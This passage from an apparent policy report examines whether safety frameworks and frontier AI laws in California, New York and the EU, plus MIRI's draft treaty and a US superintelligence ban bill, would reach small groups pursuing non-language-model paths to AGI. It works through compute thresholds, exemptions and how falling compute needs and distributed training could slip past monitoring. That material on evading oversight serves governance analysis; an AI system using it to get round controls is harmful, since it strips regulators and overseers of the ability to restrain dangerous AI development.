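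The other possibility is that a new paradigm replaces the current one, and here they give three reasons for doubt:

- The current paradigm has a head start in money and skills. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and chips and data centres built for today's methods may suit another method badly. Coursera's AI courses alone had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023.
- While the current methods keep improving, investors have little reason to fund slower and riskier research.
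- They know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing.

They also give a counterargument. The cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80 (2.4⁵), which would make a cheaper method very attractive. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of investment.

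They call their case "not decisive", since science has often changed paradigms and they can't know about every project. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

The argument from money and skills is good evidence about what large companies will do, but much weaker evidence about what a small group might find. A head start in capital protects the current paradigm only from rivals that need capital, and Byrnes forecasts that the successful rival won't need it. If he is right, Google DeepMind would also be wrong to assume that abilities don't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort rise gradually. Without such jumps, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models before the next one arrives.

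Google DeepMind also postpones work on several risks that other designs could raise first. Shah and colleagues recognise that a system which learned efficiently from its surroundings might change so much that its safety training no longer held. They leave this for later because, in early 2025, language models were poor at learning new skills on the job. They don't expect AI to edit its own weights in the foreseeable future. They also assume that dangerous abilities will appear in models from centralised developers. They warn that this assumption could fail if the danger came from several easily copied parts working together, because an attacker could rebuild any protected part without its safeguards. Hyperon's design is quite close to such a combination of parts.

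Groups whose whole aim is to build a machine that learns continuously or rewrites itself can't reasonably put off the problems this raises, as a language model company can while it watches for signs of them. They will also find fewer answers in the published plans.

### Who has a framework

A few companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would write one, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. At least eight of the 20 companies that had promised one were missing from that list. Most of the 12 are very large, but Magic is a start-up that builds coding models,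 so a company doesn't need to be Google's size to write a framework. Some of these companies are now also legally required to publish one.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026), seven experts used public evidence and a questionnaire to grade nine companies on what they had written and done. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five got a D or worse, and the index lists several of them as having no full published framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. A small group can rewrite its own framework just as easily, and fewer people will notice.

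The institute's method of choosing its nine companies almost guarantees that it will miss those pursuing alternative paths. It looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so before and were still investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It judged capability by the April 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, so a company without a chatbot could not be ranked. The institute did keep DeepSeek, which was then outside the top ten, because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. It could extend that reasoning to a well-funded company with a different method.

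### AMI Labs and other newcomers

The best-known candidate is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), which Yann LeCun started after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, and *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that it is based in Paris. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. AMI instead builds world models, which LeCun says let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

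AMI's funding is evidence both for and against Google DeepMind's argument. Investors will fund an alternative on a large scale, and researchers will move to it. O'Brien also interviewed Louis Castricato, who gave up eight years of work on language models to start a world-model company because he thought the fundamental research was over. But O'Brien reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading chatbot developers, compared with about $1 billion for AMI.

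LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Fitzgerald and colleagues coded Sanctuary AI as dismissive of safety based on a similar remark by a founder. But a founder's opinion isn't a company's safety policy. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still want to know whether a system helps attackers break into hospitals, and a framework with thresholds for misuse would be useful to a company whether or not its founders worry about extinction.

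AMI has said little about what it will sell. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI vice-president as saying the company is in a "research and building phase". The summary also mentions partnerships in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. A company can keep its product plans private and still publish research, and Tech Times describes papers that LeCun's circle released in May 2026. In METR's example, a developer would begin looking for risks at the start of the main training run, well before it has a product to discuss.

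Three other newcomers get much of the attention. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error from their own experience. Flapping Airplanes wants to train AI on far less data than language models need. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, funds a programme of brain-inspired AGI research. Neither AMI nor any of these three is on METR's list or in the Future of Life Institute's index. Their absence is very weak evidence about their safety work, since AMI had only just started when METR made its list and the institute selects companies for its index by their chatbots.

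Several of these organisations still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so they are less of a departure than they sound. Google DeepMind itself cites Silver's AlphaGo as an example of the current paradigm. AMI's main design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is a neural network that predicts an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every pixel. Such networks have weights to protect and training runs to measure, so the security parts of an ordinary framework would fit them much better than they fit Soar or Hyperon.

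The tests and the monitoring would fit less well. JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, so METR's warning about reasoning in latent space would apply if AMI scaled the design up into an agent that made its own plans. The present models are some way from that, and Tech Times describes them as brittle. AMI could make the predictions easier to inspect by training a second network to turn them into pictures, so that a person could see the predicted outcome before a robot moves. That might catch a plan to drive through a crowded corridor, but not a harm that the model had failed to predict.

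## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

Parts of the frontier safety frameworks are now law in California, New York and the European Union. Hardly any group on an alternative path comes near the compute thresholds in these laws, but compute isn't the only criterion. The two American laws cover only one broad type of AI, so some designs would fall outside them regardless of how much compute they used. The European law can cover a small model because of its capabilities.

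### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which narrows its scope in three steps.

An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Soar, Monty and Hyperon would probably all qualify. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer later makes.

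The law's definition of a foundation model may exclude more of the alternative designs than the 10²⁶ figure, which gets most of the commentary. Much of a Soar agent's knowledge comes from handwritten rules rather than a broad data set, and a system like AlphaZero produces its own data by playing itself. A lawyer could argue that billions of simulated experiences are a broad dataset too, and the statute doesn't define "broad". But a group with an unusual design could use far more than 10²⁶ operations and still argue reasonably that the law doesn't apply.

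A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute gives the two groups different duties.

| Subject | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
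| Report on each released model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them |
| Risks from using a model in-house | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Safety staff who report dangers | No gagging or retaliation, and a notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
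| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law bars all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from misleading people about these risks, but its civil penalties clause names only large developers. A smaller company that skipped its transparency report would therefore break the law without facing a fine under it, although a safety employee it punished for speaking up could sue.

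A small group might download a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and adapt it to control a robot. The adapted model may count as a frontier model, but whether the group counts as a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used or intends to use. Adapting the model would take comparatively little, so the group probably has no duties under the statute. Three trade associations wanted the text to address such cases explicitly, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from just before the bill passed, but the final statute doesn't do so.

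### What earlier drafts covered, and who reviews the scope

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, put safety protocols in place before training, and pay for outside audits. The bill would also have created a state board that could update which models the law covered.

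In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. Alternative paths to general AI raise a similar concern, but the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold.

The early drafts of SB 53 did reach further. The committee's analysis lists what the legislature took out to satisfy opponents:

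- coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold
- a revenue test of $100 million for large developers, instead of $500 million
- independent audits from 2030
- the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered
- a maximum penalty of $10 million

The first of these would have mattered most to small groups working on general models, though developers below the revenue threshold would still have been exempt from the main duties.

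The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' foundation models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The California Department of Technology must therefore report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics and the open-source community, among others. The committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on what models can do.

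This review is weaker than the powers it replaced, since only the legislature can act on the recommendations. It also has a gap that affects alternative paths, because "foundation model" isn't one of the three terms up for review and the department's task is to keep the law aimed at foundation models "at the frontier". A brain-like system that learned from its own sensors could become a serious concern without the department being required to raise it, though the department would be free to do so.

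### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment rewrote the law to resemble California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of an AI model, a foundation model and a frontier model, and its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

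The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A draft on the New York State Senate's website defined large developers by what they spent on computing, with a minimum of $5 million on one model and $100 million on all their frontier models together. A well-funded start-up with no customers could have met that test but can't meet one based on revenue. The original also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves distilled models out. This removes one of the few ways the law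 might have covered a cheap but capable system.

New York still differs from California in several ways. Developers have 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers have to register with it and pay its costs. Only large developers face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can make rules to carry out the law and consider requiring further reports. Its annual report, due from 2028, can recommend changes to the law, but the text doesn't give the office power to lower the threshold itself.

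New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. It doesn't exempt universities elsewhere, so Soar's home, the University of Michigan, would have to rely on other arguments, such as the law's definition of a "person", which seems to leave out government bodies and so perhaps public universities. California's SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Neither state exempts open-source developers.

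For now, the difference between how California and New York treat universities hardly matters, because academic groups lack the computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations. The committee's analysis of SB 53 cites this shortage as the reason for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. If public clusters grow large enough, a university laboratory could train a frontier model and would then have duties in California that it wouldn't have in New York.

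### Changes during 2026 and the federal challenge

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, the scope of SB 53 still depends partly on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state faces in implementing it. In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) counted SB 53 as the only state law that puts safety duties on frontier developers. The next day, Newsom published recommendations for standards that would apply to all AI developers.

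The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set it up on 9 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules override some state AI laws.

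None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) makes that point in a review of the year's attempts and reports EPIC's view that a president can't cancel a state law by order. Courts may still side with the task force, and bills in Congress could pre-empt parts of the state laws. SB 53 provides for this to some extent: it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept an equally strict federal system for reporting incidents. Most small groups have no duties under the state laws, so pre-emption would affect them mainly by stopping states from extending those laws later.

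### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is much broader than either state law. It regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system resembles California's definition of an AI model. The system must have some autonomy and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge but excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Soar cognitive architecture has handwritten rules, but it would probably count because it also chooses between actions and learns new rules.

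A general-purpose AI model is a narrower category. Such a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be something developers can build into other products. The Act's definition mentions models trained on large amounts of data but doesn't require that kind of training. A cognitive architecture or a brain-like system could therefore qualify if it performed enough tasks well, though it might not meet California's requirement of broad training data.

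Two compute figures help to apply the definitions:

- **10²³ FLOP** is an indication that a model is general-purpose. It comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025, and it applies to models that can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that used more compute but can only play chess isn't general-purpose. One that used less can still qualify if it is unusually general.
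- **10²⁵ FLOP** creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. This figure is in the Act itself. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

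The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to a summary quoted in the California committee's analysis, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, energy use, results on capability tests, and reach. Having at least 10,000 registered business users counts towards reach. Of the three laws, only the EU's lets officials impose the heaviest duties on a small model without new legislation.

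The Commission can use that power only if it knows the model exists and the model is already general-purpose. Most of the criteria are also easier to apply to a product with customers than to a research project. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, officials would have to notice it, gather evidence and reach a decision in that time.

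The EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research may therefore fall outside the Act. In California and New York, by contrast, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a large enough model.

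The open-source exemption is narrower. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free licence and publishes its weights and design details doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other developers. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. Open-source AI systems are also exempt from most of the Act, unless someone uses them for a prohibited or high-risk purpose or they fall under certain transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

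The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. A group that makes medical robots, for example, needs to check which dates now apply to it. The proposal did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10²⁵ figure.

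### How far a small group's computers would get

Anyone can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time in seconds.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a high-end gaming card that can perform about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds. At 40% of full speed, one card would perform

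8.3×10¹³ × 0.4 × 2.6×10⁶ ≈ 9×10¹⁹ operations,

or roughly 10²⁰. Using the card's faster circuits for 16-bit numbers would about double that.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which depends on half the numbers in a calculation being zero.) Eight of them at 40% of full speed for a year would perform

8 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 10²³ operations.

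The next table shows how long those eight chips would need to reach each legal figure. The costs assume an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

| Legal figure | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU indication of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1 year | $175,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 100 years | $17.5 million |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | $175 million |

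An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the legal thresholds cover operations of any precision, so the same chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 500 years. A group of ten with one machine doesn't need to worry about passing the American threshold by accident. But the same machine could complete the training run that Byrnes imagines for brain-like AGI, at about 2×10²² FLOP, in ten or eleven weeks.

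A company with only a few dozen employees can now afford to become a frontier developer. Recursive Superintelligence's $410 million deal with Amazon would buy about 2.3×10²⁶ operations at the price assumed here, if the company spent all of it on H100s for a single training run. It will probably spend less on any one run, because research takes many smaller experiments.

### Three imagined groups

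Suppose a nonprofit with 12 staff publishes all its code and weights under the MIT licence. Its brain-inspired system learns to handle objects, and the nonprofit has used eight H100s for a year, or 10²³ operations. That is a thousandth of the threshold in California and New York. It is right at the lower figure in Europe, but the system doesn't generate language, images or video, so the Commission's guidelines don't indicate that it is general-purpose. The open-source exemption removes most of the remaining obligations, as long as nobody uses the system to control, for example, safety equipment in a factory.

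Suppose the nonprofit makes a breakthrough and the same system learns to do most office work. The nonprofit's obligations in California and New York would not change, because the system still took only 10²³ operations to train. In Europe, the system would probably become a general-purpose model if the nonprofit supplied it as part of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away. The Commission could then designate it as posing systemic risk, and the nonprofit would lose the benefit of its open licence, but other people would already have copies of the system.

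The second group is a university laboratory with five researchers and a Soar-style cognitive architecture. If the university is in New York State, the RAISE Act exempts its academic research. If it is anywhere else, including California, neither state law covers the laboratory, because it has no foundation model and uses very little compute. The EU's exemption for scientific research applies as long as research is the system's only purpose. If two researchers start a company and sell the system to hospitals, the exemption no longer covers the version they sell, and the rules for high-risk systems may apply.

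The third is a start-up with 40 employees, $600 million from investors and no revenue. It trains a world model on video, using 2×10²⁶ operations, so that robots can plan their movements. If the result counts as a foundation model, the start-up is a frontier developer in California, and also in New York if it does any of this there. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. It doesn't need a safety framework, because it has no revenue. If a large technology company took control of it, the parent's revenue would count and the full duties would apply. A minority investment would not normally have that effect.

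The same start-up would be well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If its model is general-purpose, the start-up would have all the duties for systemic risk once it put the model on the EU market, whatever its revenue. It might argue that a model that only predicts how objects move isn't general-purpose, but that argument would get weaker with each new kind of task its robots learned.

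| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nonprofit, 10²³ operations | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly exempt, but open to designation if the model becomes general |
| University laboratory | Not covered | Exempt if in the state, otherwise not covered | Exempt while it does only research |
| Start-up, 2×10²⁶ operations | Basic duties | Basic duties if active in the state | Full duties if the model is general-purpose and on the market |

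The start-up's legal position depends heavily on how it trained its system. If it had spent the same amount on computing but used only trial and error in simulations it built itself, it could argue that it has no foundation model and so no duties under either state law.

### The case for compute thresholds

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is the most useful guide to this debate. It was written by a group of academics Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, and the committee's analysis quotes it at length. The report compares thresholds by how early a developer can know it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement.

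Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so they know in advance which duties to prepare for. Capability tests can only be run once a model exists, they cost much more than measuring compute, and experts may disagree about the results.

A high threshold also spares people who couldn't reasonably comply. Following METR's example framework would take up much of a ten-person group's time, and thousands of developers work on models that couldn't hurt anyone. One of the aims listed in SB 53's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that such companies are less likely to develop powerful models, and this has mostly been true for language models.

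SB 53 also gives small groups certainty, because a cognitive-architecture project in California doesn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. A law covering "potentially dangerous" systems would include the right projects in theory, but in practice it could deter harmless projects and let reckless groups decide that it didn't apply to them.

### The case against them

Training gets more efficient, so a fixed number covers less and less of what might be dangerous. The committee's analysis acknowledges this and gives it as a reason for the yearly review. MIRI's estimate of progress shows how quickly the problem could grow. If the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 20-fold a year, then something that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²³ in

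ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.3 years.

Eight H100s could then do it in a year. At the bottom of MIRI's range, a twofold fall each year, reaching that point would take about ten years. Either way, groups that the American laws don't cover would eventually be able to build models with today's frontier abilities. How much harm this could do depends on the type of danger. Defences against an old model's hacking skills may well improve, but a pathogen that an old model can help design will be just as deadly when newer models exist.

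Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much with alternative paths. A threshold of 10²² would cover the training run that Byrnes imagines, but also many ordinary models that nobody worries about. It still wouldn't cover Soar, because Soar has no foundation model.

Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not running many copies of a model or letting it reason for longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents without training any model, and the computing power it used to run and test them doesn't count under either state law. The EU's total covers anything meant to improve a model's abilities before its release, which might include evolving a new network by testing thousands of candidates, but wouldn't include rewriting the program around a finished model.

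Continual learning causes a similar problem. If a robot learns in a customer's warehouse for three years, its abilities may come mostly from experience after release. Under California's law, modifications count toward the total only if "the developer applies" them, and here the developer isn't applying any. A regulator would have to decide whether every robot is a separate model, and someone would have to measure the learning in each.

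The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless the legislature changed it, partly because its revenue test left out small developers of risky models. Large companies have an interest in sharing the burden with smaller rivals, but the California report also warns against thresholds based on a developer's size, because "many small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky foundation models". It gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It adds that such thresholds can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

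The report leaves room for numerical thresholds, but recommends that legislators choose measures to suit the purpose of each rule and keep the ability to change both the figures and the kind of measure. The EU's law comes closest to this, with a numerical threshold that is easy to apply in ordinary cases and a power to designate exceptions. California's yearly report could lead to something similar, but only if the legislature votes for it. A compute threshold seems a sensible way to choose which developers are the first to take on a duty as light as publishing a transparency report. But it doesn't measure safety, so the founder of a small group would be wrong to treat falling outside SB 53 as evidence that the group's system is safe.

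### Laws that apply at any size

A group below every threshold still has legal duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve obligations under other laws.

Liability for injuries is the most important of these. If a robot running a small company's software breaks someone's arm, that person can sue for negligence and, in many places, under product liability law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The MIT licence's disclaimer of liability may help against people who accepted its terms, but a passer-by hit by the robot has not agreed to them.

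The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Thousand Brains Project might benefit from that exemption, but a manufacturer that sold a robot running Monty would not.

Privacy law applies to recordings from people's homes and workplaces. Consumer protection law applies to a company that advertises a system as safe when its own tests show otherwise. Computer-crime laws apply to a person who uses an AI agent to break into someone else's servers, whether training the agent took 10¹⁸ operations or 10²⁶. The EU AI Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and its rules for high-risk uses don't depend on training compute either. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who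 report legal violations, even at a company with four people.

Most of these laws apply after something has gone wrong. They give a careful group a reason to test its system but don't specify what to test for. A lawsuit is also of little use against a company with no money or after a disaster that kills thousands.

A new Californian law, SB 813, will let the state approve independent organisations that small groups and other developers can ask to assess their AI systems for safety. As Moses explains, the assessments are voluntary, and if a developer is later sued, the court can treat an assessment as relevant but not conclusive. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving assessors, who will then need to decide whether they can assess a system that isn't a language model.

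## Proposals that would reach small groups

The laws in force regulate AI models and the companies that train or sell them. They don't cover a person who develops a better learning algorithm on a laptop and posts it online. Some proposals would restrict such research or its funding, which could cover a group of ten people without a large computer. The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, which once kept its own research secret and now campaigns for an international halt.

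### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency between governments.

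The agreement would limit the size of training runs:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The proposed upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, took about four times the proposed limit. People could continue to use existing models under the proposal.

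To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and require any collection larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed they perform roughly 6.3×10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would reach the lower limit in

10²² ÷ (6.3×10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6×10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days.

Sixteen chips would need five years to reach the upper threshold. A group with that many would have to ask permission for any run longer than 18 days, but no inspector would be on site to notice if it didn't ask. Byrnes's imagined training run for brain-like AGI would need approval because it uses 2×10²² FLOP, but the ten H100s he expects researchers to use could legally be kept in an ordinary office.

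### The ban on research

The agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the limits on compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which by the same estimate cut the requirement 7.2-fold alone, equal to about two years of progress.

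According to the proposal, other paradigms would probably need far less compute than deep learning, so the agreement "would not be robust to their success". Yet the research ban would initially cover only certain work related to machine learning. The coalition could extend it to another paradigm if that paradigm seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

For most of the groups in GCRI's surveys, the effect depends on when the coalition would do that. Byrnes expects a successful new approach to look irrelevant until at most two years before superintelligence. If he is right, the American and Chinese governments could act earlier only by agreeing to ban a field that most experts still considered a curiosity. If they waited for impressive results, they might have only months to negotiate, and the method would probably be public by then.

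Scher and colleagues think officials could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and run whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two limits used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, since a new algorithm would be evidence of banned research. That check could prevent an alternative project from doing runs of this size, because its method is unlikely to be on the list.

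Identifying who could contribute to a different paradigm is much harder. The candidates include neuroscientists, game programmers and retired engineers who have never worked for an AI company. The GCRI team missed six projects in 2017 because they weren't public yet, even though those projects weren't hiding from inspectors. A group like the Thousand Brains Project would be the easiest to check, since an official could watch its research meetings online. If governments relied mostly on public evidence, they would give other groups a reason to stop publishing.

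### How falling compute needs defeat monitoring

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Limits on training work only if dangerous models need large clusters and everything trainable below the limit is harmless. More efficient algorithms undermine both conditions.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A single high-end gaming card running for a year performs about 10²¹ operations, so work that takes 10²⁴ today would fit on that card in

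ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

at the slow rate, or about 1.7 years at the fast one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough for brain-like AGI.

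Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. That ranking makes sense because police can seize smuggled chips but can't make people forget a paper they have read.

Some alternative designs would be hard to regulate under the agreement even while they still needed a lot of compute. The agreement lets people run existing models but restricts training new ones, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or more GPUs to train and only a few to run. Barnett points out that this sharp distinction is a feature of the current paradigm. Monty learns while it runs, so an inspector couldn't permit its use while preventing its training.

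Hyperon could be trained across many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it. These measures partly answer Goertzel's claim that nobody could enforce a pause on a decentralised network. They would be intrusive and would miss some training, but a network whose operators had to hide its traffic from internet providers would struggle to attract the public participation that Hyperon depends on.

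Barnett recommends acting early because the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it. For large clusters, this mostly means keeping track of expensive equipment. Acting early on new paradigms is much more demanding, because it means restricting people's research before there is good evidence that the research is dangerous.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban AI based on its capabilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI capable of disempowering humanity. A system that only matched human abilities across a broad range of domains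 would usually count as AGI, so most groups pursuing AGI are trying to build something the bill would prohibit. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also covers systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's critical article, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and describes the traits concerning AI research and hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes those concerning weapons, deception and self-modification.

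| Precursor trait | A small project that might have it |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents |
| Can get round restrictions to hack into computers | A Soar agent with enough rules about networks |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A program that searches for new drugs |
| Can deceive people | A program that plays poker |
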